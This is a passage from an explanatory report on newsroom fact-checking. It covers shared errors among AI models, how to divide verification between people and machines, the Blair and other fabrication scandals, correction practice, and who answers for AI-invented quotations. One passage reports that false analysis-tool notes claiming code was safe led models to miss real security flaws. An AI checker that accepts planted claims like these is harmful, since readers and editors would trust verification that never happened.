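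Models from the same company shared more errors than models from different companies did. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges to grade the others' answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

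Adding a second model from a different company therefore helps less than it seems to. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and one Claude model were both wrong on 15 questions, and GPT-4.1 and another were both wrong on 14. In each pair, the two models chose the same wrong answer on ten of those questions. GPT-4.1's overlap with the third Claude model could have been chance. When asked again, the models usually repeated the shared wrong answers. With so few questions, the rate of shared errors is uncertain, and a flaw in a question could mislead both models.

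A vote among many models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

That result also suggests that several models are more useful for flagging questions to check than for voting on the answers. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. The vote was wrong on 15.7%, so in about nine out of ten of its mistakes, at least one model was right. A reviewer who looked up every question on which the models disagreed would have caught most of the vote's mistakes, though agreement is still a weak reason to skip the source. With 15 models, that could mean looking up a great many questions, but with two or three it may be manageable.

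For numerical estimates, the loss from shared errors is easy to calculate. If the errors of *n* estimates have an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent estimates:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Together, the three models' forecasts were worth about 1.2 independent ones. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.2, three people's forecasts are worth about 2.1 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models estimating rough quantities. Thirty such estimates are worth 1.65 independent ones,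 and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.7. Asking the same model again added even less, with a correlation of 0.91.

Most of these models are small or out of date, and newer ones make fewer mistakes overall. Models are also more likely to give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions than in free text. But more accurate models share more of their errors, so better models may not have solved the problem. Giving the second model the source record is a more reliable remedy than choosing a different brand, because a model that can read the engineer's estimate doesn't have to rely on its training.

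People and models seem to share fewer errors than models share with each other. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with the human scores. The low correlation doesn't by itself show that the AI reviewers are useful, since random scores would also correlate weakly with human ones. At another conference, which gave authors both kinds of review, survey participants rated the AI reviews higher at identifying technical errors, but also found them more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues. They saw the two kinds of review as complementary.

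Models can also check less carefully when they are given another checker's findings. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes that appeared to come from an analysis program. Notes falsely stating that the code contained a necessary safety check lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes falsely stating that a safety check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

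Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. One model's accuracy rose by 12 points when each note was checked in a separate step and the model was shown which ones had failed. A second model's gain was smaller and could have been chance. A newsroom that uses an AI checker should therefore avoid telling it that an editor has already verified the quotations, because the editor may be wrong and the model is likely to accept the claim.

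### Dividing the work between people and machines

The evidence favours giving machines the searching and people the claims that depend on someone outside the text. Applied to the pool story, the split could look like this:

| Claim | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted 5–4 | Compares the figure with the minutes | Looks only if they differ |
| Repairs would cost $2.3 million | Finds the passage in the engineer's estimate | Reads it and confirms that the figure covers the whole job |
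| The coach called the vote "a betrayal" | Finds the moment in the recording | Plays the recording and phones the coach |
| Cost was the reason for the closure | Lists it as a separate claim | Decides whether the minutes support it |
| The councillor's brother owns the land | Finds the property record | Confirms with the councillor that the owner is his brother |

A machine checker should return the source passage along with its verdict. An editor can read the passage in a few seconds and see whether it supports the claim, but if she gets only "true", she has to trust the tool or repeat the search. She also needs to see which claims the machine found no source for, because an invented quotation would be among them.

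Liu and Gao cite research showing that people are less likely to rely on an AI's wrong answer if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. So the editor could mark the claims that the story depends on, and decide how to check them, before she opens the machine's list. If she starts from the list, she may never notice that it leaves out the claim about why the pool closed.

An editor who spends two minutes on each claim needs 40 minutes to check a story with 20 claims from scratch. If the machine finds passages for 16 of them and she spends 20 seconds on each, those take a little over five minutes. She can then spend five minutes on each of the four claims that need phone calls, more than twice as long as before, and finish in about 25 minutes.

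She could use the time she has saved to pick two of the 16 at random and check them from scratch, without looking at the machine's passage. Over 50 stories, that makes 100 checks. If five of them find errors that she and the machine both missed, the desk can look at what the five have in common.

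## Warnings, complaints and corrections after publication

If the pool story quotes the swimming coach saying something she never said, she will probably know before anyone at the paper does. The paper finds out only if she complains, and her complaint helps only if it reaches someone who can correct the story and look into where the quotation came from. By 2003 *The New York Times* had years of warnings about its reporter Jayson Blair, but few of them reached the editors who were giving him work.

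### A record that stayed on one desk

Blair arrived as an intern in 1998 and went on to the metropolitan desk. According to Journal-isms' *RTNDA*, the committee that later investigated the affair wrote that he "committed more mistakes than anyone else on metro". He still got a promotion to the permanent staff. The desk's editor, Jonathan Landman, thought Blair wasn't ready but didn't press the point, because a senior editor wanted the promotion and race made the question sensitive. Blair was black and had joined through a diversity programme. The committee acknowledged that race had played a part but called it simplistic to blame the programme for what Blair did.

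In April 2002 Landman sent a memo urging the paper to stop Blair from writing for it "right now". Managers warned Blair that he could lose his job, and he took a leave. When he returned, editors saw his work become more accurate and believed the problem was under control. They sent him to the sports desk and then, in October, to the national desk to cover the sniper attacks around Washington. By December he was the lead reporter on that story. Rieder (2003), in *The Jayson Blair Affair*, reports that nobody had told the national editor or the Washington bureau about his record.

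Officials disputed Blair's sniper stories. Robert Horan, the chief prosecutor in Fairfax County, Virginia, called a press conference to denounce one article as "dead wrong". He wouldn't specify the errors, even to Blair's editors, because he did not want to discuss evidence in public. The paper stood by the story, and its editors never asked Blair to name the anonymous sources behind two of his scoops. Officials sometimes deny true stories, so Horan's denial alone would have been weak evidence of a problem, but Landman's memo would have given the editors a reason to take it seriously.

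According to National Review (2003), Howard Kurtz of *The Washington Post* reported that the *Times* had run 50 corrections on Blair's stories. Each correction fixes one claim, and an editor reading the fiftieth can't tell that there were 49 others unless somebody has kept count. Blair's expenses held another clue, a Brooklyn restaurant receipt submitted for a meal he claimed to have had in Washington. An administrative assistant reviewed his expenses, not an editor who knew where he was supposed to be.

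An essay in Nieman Reports compares this to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the *normalization of deviance*, in which people get used to a problem because nothing terrible has come of it yet. Engineers had found problems with the space shuttle's rubber seals in seven of nine launches in the year before a failed seal destroyed *Challenger*. Blair's corrections could easily have had the same effect on his editors, since the paper had survived each one.

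### People who let it pass

The Los Angeles Times' *Subjects Seem Unfazed by a Reporter's Misdeeds* reported on why people whom Blair had misrepresented hadn't complained. Blair had falsely written in a front-page story that James Klingel, a wounded Marine, had a girlfriend and a permanent disability. Klingel's mother thought the story "wasn't all that wrong". Blair had spoken to Michael and Martha Gardner only by phone, but he wrote as though he had spent a day in their house. They noticed the inaccuracies but still sent the paper a letter thanking him. Donald and Glenda Nelson, whom he described reading a letter at their kitchen table, had never spoken to the *Times* and didn't know it had written about them.

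Some people did try to complain. Blair made up a quotation from Pete Mahoney, an athletics official at Kent State University, about a scheme to inflate attendance at football games. The two had only exchanged voicemails. Mahoney thought it was futile to argue with a newspaper, but his boss, Laing Kennedy, made more than a dozen calls to Blair and to the sports department. Kennedy spoke briefly to Blair once, and nobody else called him back.

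On 26 April 2003 the *Times* published Blair's story about Juanita Anguiano, whose son was the last American soldier missing in Iraq. Macarena Hernandez, a former colleague of Blair's, had recently written about the same woman for the *San Antonio Express-News*. She noticed the similarities between the stories and told her editors, according to Plagiarism Today's *Looking Back*. Robert Rivard, the editor of the *Express-News*, emailed the executive editor of the *Times* on 29 April, and Blair resigned on 1 May.

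This complaint had two advantages over Kennedy's. It went from one editor to another, bypassing Blair and his desk, and it came with a published article that anyone could compare with Blair's. The *Times* then assigned five reporters, two researchers and three editors to check the 73 stories he had written since October. *The Independent* reported that they found problems in at least 36.

### The public editor and the error database

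The *Times* set up a committee of 25 staff and three outside journalists, chaired by the assistant managing editor Allan Siegal. In its July 2003 report, the committee mainly blamed editors who did not pass on or respond to a series of warning signs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York Times to Add Ombudsman to Its Staff*. It also described a newsroom climate of "isolation, intimidation, favoritism and unrelenting pressure", in which people were presumably slow to bring bad news to their superiors.

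The paper agreed to appoint a public editor, who would hear complaints and write independently about its coverage. It also created two senior editor posts, one responsible for standards and the other for hiring and careers. Joann Byrd, an outside member of the committee and a former ombudsman of *The Washington Post*, told PBS's *Policing Papers* that a public editor gives people someone fairly senior to call. That would have helped Kennedy but not the Nelsons, who didn't know there was anything to complain about.

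In 2005 a second New York Times committee under Siegal reported on what still needed fixing, in *Preserving Our Readers' Trust*. The committee admitted that the *Times* was harder for readers to reach than any other major American newspaper. It also found a widespread belief in the newsroom that fact-checking was someone else's job. The paper had published almost 3,200 corrections in the previous year, and the committee wanted a database of their causes. Whoever was responsible for an error would have to fill in a form with a draft correction and an explanation of how the error happened and how it could have been avoided.

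The committee feared that routinely using individual error counts in evaluations would cause resentment and obscure the database's purpose, which was to reduce errors. It therefore proposed that only the paper's top editors, department heads and the editor running the database should see who had made each error. This seems a reasonable compromise. The national editor was a department head, so he could then have looked up Blair's record before assigning him the sniper story, though he would still have had to think to check.

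The *Times* eliminated its public editor position in 2017. Its publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., argued that readers on social media and across the internet had together become a more vigilant watchdog than one person could be.

### The first flag

In 2007, Dominic Lasorsa and Jia Dai studied ten well-known deceptions at American news organisations. They found that colleagues had usually overlooked an early warning, or "first flag", before the deception was exposed, often about the reporter's earliest work. Blair had been a controversial figure at his journalism school and as an intern at *The Boston Globe*. The *Globe* columnist Patricia Smith, who resigned after inventing people and events, had left warning signs more than a dozen years earlier at the *Chicago Sun-Times*.

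Warning signs like these are easier to see after the fact. Suppose that one reporter in 500 fabricates and always shows an early warning sign, and that one honest reporter in 20 shows a similar sign through carelessness or bad luck. Among 500 reporters, about 26 would show the sign, and all but one of them would be honest. A first warning sign is therefore a good reason to ask for a reporter's notes, but not enough to accuse anyone. Lasorsa and Dai started from known deceivers, so their ten cases can't show how common such signs are among honest reporters.

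The deceptive stories in their study were also more likely than authentic ones to run on the front page or the cover and to concern a subject that made secrecy seem natural. They had more sources, and more varied ones. A reporter who invents sources can invent many of them, so a long list might falsely reassure an editor.

Several of these traits apply only to a person who is avoiding checks or trying to impress an editor. They would not have helped anyone find the wrong print schedule in *The Advocate-Messenger*'s article about itself. To learn where its AI tools go wrong, a newsroom needs a record of its own errors, but most errors are never recorded.

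### How much newspapers get wrong and how little they correct

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota mailed newspaper stories to the people named in them and asked what was wrong. They found errors in 46% of the stories. In a study published in 2005, Scott Maier of the University of Oregon and Philip Meyer used much the same method on 14 American newspapers. Sources reported at least one factual error in 48% of the stories, and the figure rose to 61% when complaints such as overemphasis were included.

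Maier then checked how many of the factual errors the newspapers had corrected. According to Slate, researchers collected 3,600 local stories from ten papers and wrote to one main source for each, and 69% replied. These sources reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The papers had published corrections for 23 of those stories, or just under 2%, and the best paper had corrected 4.2%.

Only 130 of the sources said they had told the paper about an error, and their complaints led to four corrections. The other 19 corrections concerned stories whose main source had not complained, so the papers must have learned of those errors in some other way. Maier writes in Nieman Reports that sources thought a correction would do little good, or feared that the paper would retaliate. Complaints were even rarer in his earlier survey in Raleigh, North Carolina, where 1% of the 262 sources who had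 spotted mistakes had contacted the paper, Solomon reported for the radio programme *On the Media*.

These high error rates depend on the sources being right, and some were surely wrong or merely annoyed. Most of the errors were also small, such as a wrong job title. *Getting the Facts Straight in a Digital Era* (Porlezza and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that American sources gave the factual errors an average rating of 2.8 on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). But it also cites an Irish study in which researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29. That sample is small, but it suggests that the high rates aren't just due to oversensitive sources.

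These rates are far above the five in 100 human-written articles in which Russell and colleagues found a hallucinated claim. They were looking for a narrower kind of error, and they checked the articles as outsiders, whereas a source knows her own job title and what she said. In Maier and Meyer's study, sources said they had been misquoted in 21% of the stories, and an outsider can seldom detect a misquotation without a recording. Both the five in 100 and the 41 in 100 for AI-generated articles are therefore probably too low as estimates of how many articles contain any factual error.

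Newspapers have some reason to keep corrections rare. Nieman Lab's *The corrections dilemma* (2023) reports research in which corrections gave people a more accurate understanding but made them trust the news outlet less. Desks have another reason if their editor judges them by how many corrections they run. The *Times* averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine in 2004, and Slate's writer thinks the number rose because the paper had begun to ask for complaints more actively. When National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy in 2008, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in a month as in the previous two years, an increase too large to be explained by less accurate reporting.

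### How fabrications came to light

The table covers the five older scandals and seven recent cases, most of them involving AI.

| Case | Found by | How |
|---|---|---|
| Janet Cooke, 1981 | Editors at another paper | *The Toledo Blade* compared her biography with its own information |
| Stephen Glass, 1998 | A rival | Penenberg tried to follow up the story |
| Jayson Blair, 2003 | A reporter at another paper | Hernandez recognised her own story |
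| "A Rape on Campus", 2014 | The writer and rivals | Erdely looked for the lifeguard after publication, while other journalists were questioning the account |
| Claas Relotius, 2018 | A colleague | Moreno investigated their joint story |
| "Margaux Blanchard", 2025 | An editor elsewhere | Furedi looked for more details of a place in a pitch |
| *New York Times* book review, 2026 | A reader | The reader contacted the paper |
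| Ars Technica, 2026 | The person quoted | Shambaugh knew what he had written |
| Peter Vandermeersch, 2026 | A reporter at his former paper | *NRC* looked for the quotations and asked the people quoted |
| Poilievre quotation, 2026 | A reader | The reader questioned it on social media |
| Swalwell article, 2026 | An editor, by the company's account | The editor thought a sentence unclear |
| *Berlingske*, 2026 | A rival | *Information* tried to find the professors |

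Journalists at other publications account for six of the 12 cases, or seven with the rivals who questioned *Rolling Stone*'s story. This doesn't mean that rivals are the best protection, because the table omits errors caught before publication and so makes internal checks look worse than they are. Journalists also write up the errors they find in other publications, whereas a wrong quotation that a paper fixes after a phone call seldom becomes widely known.

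The bigger gap is the invented stories nobody has found. Suppose 100 invented stories ran in a decade, 40 on subjects a rival might follow up and 60 about untraceable people abroad. If rivals exposed four of the 40 and nobody exposed any of the 60, every known case would be a rival's discovery, and 96 would remain undetected. A table of the four known cases would contain no information about the 60 stories that no rival would have checked.

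Most of the discoverers had information that didn't come from the writer, such as a personnel file, a blog or an earlier article. In all five older scandals, someone had also raised a doubt or complaint before the exposure. Courtland Milloy told his editor he was losing faith in Cooke's story, Alec Baldwin's representative complained about Glass, and a reader sent *Der Spiegel* a list of Relotius's errors three years before the exposure. The people who received these warnings either explained them away or did nothing.

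### A reply the next day and a correction 16 days later

The false Poilievre quotation tests Sulzberger's argument about readers. The *Times* published it on 14 April 2026. According to Unpublished, a reader called Iris questioned it on 15 April in a reply to the reporter's post on the social network Bluesky. The paper corrected it on 1 May.

The watchdog did find the error. But a reply on social media goes to the writer, as Kennedy's calls had gone to Blair, and nobody has a duty to record or answer it. What happened to the complaint next is not public, and the reporter may not have seen it for days. The false quotation stayed online for more than two weeks, although someone with the right speech could have checked it in a few minutes.

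A public editor wouldn't necessarily have been faster. In 2009, *The Washington Post*'s ombudsman discovered hundreds of unanswered correction requests, a few of them from 2004. The paper cut the backlog after giving 30 editors and staff remedial training. A simple rule might do more than either arrangement. Every complaint about a claim, including one made in a public reply, would go to an editor who did not work on the story. That editor would have to open the source record within a working day and write down what it contained.

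The correction also needs to reach the people who saw the error. In January 2011 several American news organisations wrongly reported that the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords had died after a shooting. CNN, Fox News and the *Times* deleted their tweets, while National Public Radio left its tweet up as part of the record. People who had missed the update kept sharing the false report, in several cases three hours or more after it first spread. Deleting a false claim slows its spread but can look like concealment, so it makes sense to remove the claim and leave a visible note of what was wrong. The *Sacramento Bee* removed the Swalwell sentence without a correction, so readers of the first version had no way to learn of the problem.

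### An error log for tools and tasks

The *Chicago Tribune* hired a retired editor to look for mistakes in the paper and sorted them by type. One year, about two thirds of the errors in obituaries concerned a few details, such as the time of the memorial service or the names of the survivors, so the desk knew which details to call the family about. Each section of the paper then got a quarterly report on its errors.

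A log of AI errors could work the same way, with an entry for every false claim found before or after publication. Much of the form could come from the *Times*'s 2005 proposal. Each entry would also need the name and version of the tool, the task it was doing, what the source record contained, and who found the error. The task matters because the same chatbot may be safe for one job and dangerous for another. If a desk's log has ten entries for "quotation taken from a summary" and one for "headline suggestions", the desk knows to forbid taking quotations from summaries first.

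The desk also has to count how often people use the tool for each task, because error counts alone can make the more reliable task look worse. Twelve errors in 3,000 weather summaries is a rate of 0.4%, while six errors in 60 quotation searches is 10%.

The *Times* had good reason to hide reporters' names in its database, but everyone can be allowed to see the names of tools. That would avoid repeating the mistake of the Blair case, in which one desk didn't pass on what the next one needed to know. Business reporters could see that the politics desk's tool had put quotation marks around a summary before they made the same error. A reporter who expects trouble for using AI will leave the tool's name off the form, so the form shouldn't be used as evidence in a disciplinary case over an honest mistake.

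### Random audits of published stories

An error log contains only errors that somebody noticed. To fill that gap, Stray proposed a continuous random audit, in which one person rechecks a couple of published stories every day by asking the sources or redoing the research. A paper that publishes 1,000 stories a month could estimate its error rate to within about 12 percentage points, at 95% confidence, by checking 60 of them. Three months of checks would narrow that to about seven points. (Stray gives ten and six, which are slightly too small for that confidence level.) Auditing AI-assisted and other stories separately would let a paper compare their error rates, though each estimate would be less precise.

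If the *Times* had run such an audit on a random 6% of its stories, it would have had about an 89% chance of including at least one of Blair's 36 problem stories. The auditor would also have had to phone the people in the story, since several people Blair wrote about thought his errors too ordinary to report. The Nelsons would have said at once that they had never met him.

An audit is much less likely to find a rare error. If one story in 500 contains an invented quotation, an audit of 60 stories a month has only about an 11% chance of finding one in a given month. A newspaper depends on the people named in its stories to report such errors.

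### Telling people that a story quotes them

On 31 March 2026 the editor of the journal *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard. The journal had published an article that falsely cited six scholars, including her. The editor apologised and told her the journal was retracting the article. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that, according to Richardson, the editor had informed everyone the hallucinated citations could have harmed. She suspects that most hallucinated citations are never discovered.

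That notice went out after the journal knew of the error. A newspaper could also write to the people in a story on the day it is published, sending them a link, the words it attributes to them, and a reply address that doesn't belong to the writer. The Nelsons would then have known that the *Times* had placed them at their kitchen table. Maier's research suggests that people will answer. Sources reported errors in 1,220 stories when his team asked them, but they had contacted the newspapers about only 130 of those stories.

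The *Times* considered something similar in 2005 and rejected it. Its committee had looked at newspapers that sent questionnaires to people in their stories, and it feared that the practice would undercut reporters and invite dishonest sources to dispute accurate quotations. It preferred to let reporters ask for feedback themselves, which would not have exposed Blair. The worry about dishonest sources is fair, since politicians do regret things they have said. But sources can dispute a quotation without a questionnaire, and a reporter with a recording can prove it is accurate. The worry about undercutting reporters carries less weight when a model wrote the sentence, because the reporter never vouched for it from her own knowledge.

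For the pool story, the notices would go to the coach, the engineer and the councillor. A site that publishes 50 stories a day would send about 150 notices. Software can send them, but a person would have to read the replies. An invented person can't reply, but the notices may still help, because somebody has to find a working address for everyone named in the story. If nobody can find one for a quoted professor, the editor knows before any email goes out that the professor may be invented.

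### Looking for the same error elsewhere

When the *Cape Cod Times* found that its longtime reporter Karen Jeffrey had invented people, it reviewed her past work. Beaujon reported in *Longtime Cape Cod Times writer Karen Jeffrey fabricated sources* that the review found at least 34 stories with fabricated sources. The newspaper lacked complete sets of its reporters' stories from before 1998, which limited how far back it could look.

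Two days after publishing the false Shambaugh quotation, Ars Technica announced that it had reviewed its recent work and found no other problems. Reviewing one writer's stories suits a human fabricator, who keeps the habit when changing desks, but an AI tool can make the same mistake for everyone who uses it. If a tool has presented its own summary of a politician's views as a quotation, the review should cover every story for which any reporter used that tool to look up what somebody said.

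That search is possible only if the newspaper knows which stories those are. In the audit of American newspapers, hardly any of the flagged articles that researchers read disclosed the use of AI. If the newsroom's own files don't record it either, an editor who discovers one false quotation has to recheck every story or ask colleagues to remember which ones involved AI. If reporters noted their use of AI in the publishing system when they filed each story, the editor would have a list to start from. The most urgent stories to check would be those that attribute words to a named person, and for each, the editor would need the recording or document the words came from.

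## Who answers for a false claim

Suppose the paper has corrected the invented quotation attributed to the swimming coach and apologised to her. She may still want to know whose fault it was. The reporter copied the quotation from a chatbot and an editor approved it. But a manager had chosen the chatbot and doubled the number of stories that editor had to handle, and the company earned money from those stories. News organisations have dealt with such cases in very different ways.

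### Who paid in four cases

*The New York Times* at first blamed Jayson Blair alone. In the paper's account of the affair, published on 11 May 2003, its publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., said Blair was the person who had done this and asked people not to demonise the executives. Many of his staff disagreed. On 5 June the executive editor, Howell Raines, and the managing editor, Gerald Boyd, resigned. Neither had invented anything, but they ran a newsroom where warnings about Blair had not reached the people giving him assignments.

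At *Der Spiegel*, the two senior journalists closest to Claas Relotius kept their jobs but lost their promotions. Ullrich Fichtner had been due to become editor-in-chief and Matthias Geyer a kind of managing editor. In March 2019 the magazine gave them both "special tasks" instead. Before the commission had finished its work, Steffen Klusmann, one of the editors-in-chief, wrote that it had found that neither man "bears any personal responsibility for the cases of fraud", according to CJR's *Changes at Der Spiegel, soul-searching in German media* (2019).

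Outsiders disagreed about whether this was a punishment. Alex Clarkson, who studies German media at King's College London, suspected that the magazine was avoiding expensive severance payments. The media journalist Stefan Niggemeier thought it had found the two men nice positions. Their lost promotions suggest that they bore some responsibility, but the magazine never explained for what. *Verantwortung erfolgreich delegiert* (2020), an analysis of press coverage of the affair, found that *Der Spiegel* largely held Relotius himself responsible. It counts who blamed whom, so it can't show whether the magazine was right.

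Ars Technica fired Benj Edwards within weeks of publishing the false Shambaugh quotation, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Edwards had publicly taken "full responsibility" and cleared his co-author. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), he also admitted that he had not checked the quotations against the original blog post, and he had asked the site to take the story down once he realised the mistake. The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, called the error a "serious failure of our standards", but he did not say in his note who had edited the story or what that person had checked. The site later said it had taken "the appropriate internal steps" and did not comment on personnel decisions.

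The *Times* faulted only the reporter in its 2026 note on the Poilievre quotation and did not mention the editors who handled the story. The paper had no further comment when CJR asked.

The contrast with 2003 is partly fair. Blair and Relotius deceived their editors for years, which gave the editors many chances to notice, while the two reporters in 2026 each made one known mistake in good faith. But those two mistakes were similar, and one reporter lost his job over his, while the only public result of the other's was one sentence in a note. Neither publication told readers whether an editor had been expected to open the source, so nobody outside can judge whether the right person took the blame.

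### A reading list that nobody read

On 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a supplement called "Heat Index", which recommended *Nightshade Market* by Min Jin Lee and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir for summer reading. Both novelists are real, but neither had written the book listed under their name. More than half of the titles on the list were fake, according to *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025). *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had published the same supplement three days earlier.

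Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had put the package together in February with the help of AI and had not checked the results. He worked for King Features, which sells comics, puzzles and columns to newspapers and belongs to the magazine company Hearst. King Features had a strict policy against using AI to create material, and said Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of it. Bauder could not find out who at the company was responsible for editing Buscaglia's work.

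The newspapers relied on King Features in turn. An executive at Chicago Public Media, which owns the *Sun-Times*, told 404 Media that the company had licensed the section (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that the company had not reviewed it and had never reviewed such inserts, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher. The *Inquirer*'s newsroom had no part in editing the supplement either, although the paper's name was on the cover (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content*, 2025).

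This arrangement had worked for a long time. The *Inquirer* had bought comics and puzzles from King Features for more than 40 years, and comic strips don't need fact-checking. But a reading list contains factual claims, and neither paper checked it. Anyone at the three companies could have caught the problem by looking up a few titles in a bookseller's catalogue.

Buscaglia wrote on Facebook that he was "completely at fault". King Features stopped working with him. Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list* reports that the *Sun-Times* did not charge subscribers for the issue, replaced the section in its electronic edition with an editor's note, and began changing its rules for material from other companies. The *Inquirer*'s editor promised to look at better vetting.

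Defector, a sports and culture site, asked who had decided to buy the insert and how it got into the paper. The *Sun-Times* journalists' union said its members had not known about it. The cover carried the paper's name and gave readers no sign that another company had produced the pages, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025). Buscaglia was at fault for the false titles, but he did not decide that the *Sun-Times* would print dozens of pages under its own name without reading them, and whoever made that decision has not publicly answered for it.

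### Whose name goes on a machine's version

A byline normally tells readers who did the reporting and who stands behind the text. When a program rewrites a reporter's story, the reporter may not be the person who stands behind the new text. McClatchy's reporters and managers were arguing about this.

There is a case for keeping the reporter's name, because she did the work the AI version depends on and readers should be able to find out where the facts came from. But a line such as "based on reporting by" would credit her without implying that she approved the new wording. A second line could name the person who compared the AI version with the original. An editor's byline would be honest if the editor had made that comparison and could have stopped the article. Putting an editor's name on a version only because the reporter refused, as McClatchy was prepared to do, would leave readers no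 better informed.

Politico's contract with its journalists' union required 60 days' notice and bargaining before the company introduced AI tools that would materially change the journalists' jobs. It also required AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the agreement with two AI products.

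The first, Live Summaries, put AI-written text prominently on the home page during the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. Nobody edited it, and it ran outside the normal publishing system. According to Talking Biz News, the union had complained that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style rules barred, and that the company quietly removed errors instead of following its corrections procedure. The second product, Report-Builder, generated 500-word reports for paying subscribers. No editor had reviewed the reports, which cited the journalists' bylined articles but contained "glaring errors". A subscriber could easily have assumed that the cited journalists vouched for the report.

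The arbitrator rejected the idea that speed could make up for this. He wrote that if accuracy and accountability were the baseline, AI as Politico had used it could not yet match human work. Politico later agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, NewsGuild announced.

The ruling is unusual because it held the company that launched the tools responsible for them, not an individual reviewer, though there had been no reviewer to blame. But this account comes from the union, and the arbitrator was deciding whether Politico had kept a contract with its staff, not what it owed its readers. Other newsrooms can't count on the same protection. The NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, told Axios for *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) that 85 to 90 of the union's contracts have explicit AI provisions, and most American workers have no union.

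### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the people who work with it can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and of those who built it. She called such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and suddenly returned control to pilots who had had little practice flying by hand in such conditions.

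The term applies only when someone takes the blame for a system they had little control over. It fits the McClatchy reporters who reviewed the Swalwell article well, because they could not refuse the text, but the company used their review to defend it. It fits Edwards less well, because he chose to use the tools and had the original blog post in front of him. His illness makes the mistake easier to forgive, but there is no public evidence that his employer made him work that day.

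For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), Yu, Chi and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Six of them held a human author or editor responsible for AI errors, though mostly in answer to hypothetical questions. One interviewee felt sorry for a busy, stressed colleague who had lost her position over an AI-generated image in a news report, but thought the outcome was right because journalists "own our stories".

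Another interviewee, who worked for a state-affiliated outlet in China, said that given their pay and resources, "I can only verify so far". A third thought management should be responsible, since no organisation can hire 15,000 people to double-check AI text, but made an exception for employees who were negligent or skipped the approval procedure. Yu and colleagues point out that this exception can shift the blame back to individuals where the organisation has made its procedure hard to follow. An editor with ten minutes per story has to skip part of the procedure, and so breaks the rules.

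The 16 interviews can't establish how often this happens, but they show that journalists may accept the blame willingly, out of professional pride. A reporter's public apology is therefore weak evidence that nobody else contributed to the error.

### One answerable person or several

The strongest reason to name one person is that the coach then knows whom to call, and that person knows the call will come to them. The editors of "Jimmy's World" each relied on the others to check the story. An editor who knows that she alone will have to explain a false quotation has a good reason to open the source. Naming her also requires no money or committee.

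But she can check only what her time and tools allow. Suppose an extra AI story earns the company $20 and has a 1% chance of containing a false claim that does $5,000 of harm. The expected harm is $50, so a company that had to pay for it would not publish the story. If the reviewer takes the blame instead, the company keeps the $20 and gains by publishing another. At 50 stories a day, it would earn $1,000 while causing an average of $2,500 of harm. If the company fires the reviewer after an error, it still gains by publishing more stories, and her replacement will have the same ten minutes.

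For this reason, Yu and colleagues want accountability to extend to the people who require AI use, configure it and set the conditions for review. Those people can prevent many errors at once, for example by halving the number of stories, while a reviewer can only prevent them one at a time.

When many people share responsibility, none of them may act on it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Suppose checking a claim takes effort worth $10 to the person who does it and reduces the expected loss from an error by $30. Someone who would bear the whole loss will check it. If four people would each bear a quarter of the loss, each gains only $7.50 by checking, so none of them has enough reason to do it. Few people calculate like this, but most have seen chores go undone in a shared kitchen.

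The problem comes from dividing one duty among four parties. It largely disappears if each has a different duty and answers for all of it. The reviewer then answers for whether she opened the source, and the manager answers for whether the reviewer had time to open it. Both can fail, so neither can use the other's failure as an excuse. The coach can still have one person to call, whose job is to correct the story and find out which duties were not done.

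Assigning separate duties takes more work than naming one responsible person, and people will argue about where one duty ends and the next begins. A reviewer may say she had no time to check a claim, and her manager may say that she did. A log of how many drafts she received, how long she spent on each and whether she opened the sources would settle many of these arguments. Without a log, the manager will probably win them because managers have more power.

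### What European law asks of a reviewer

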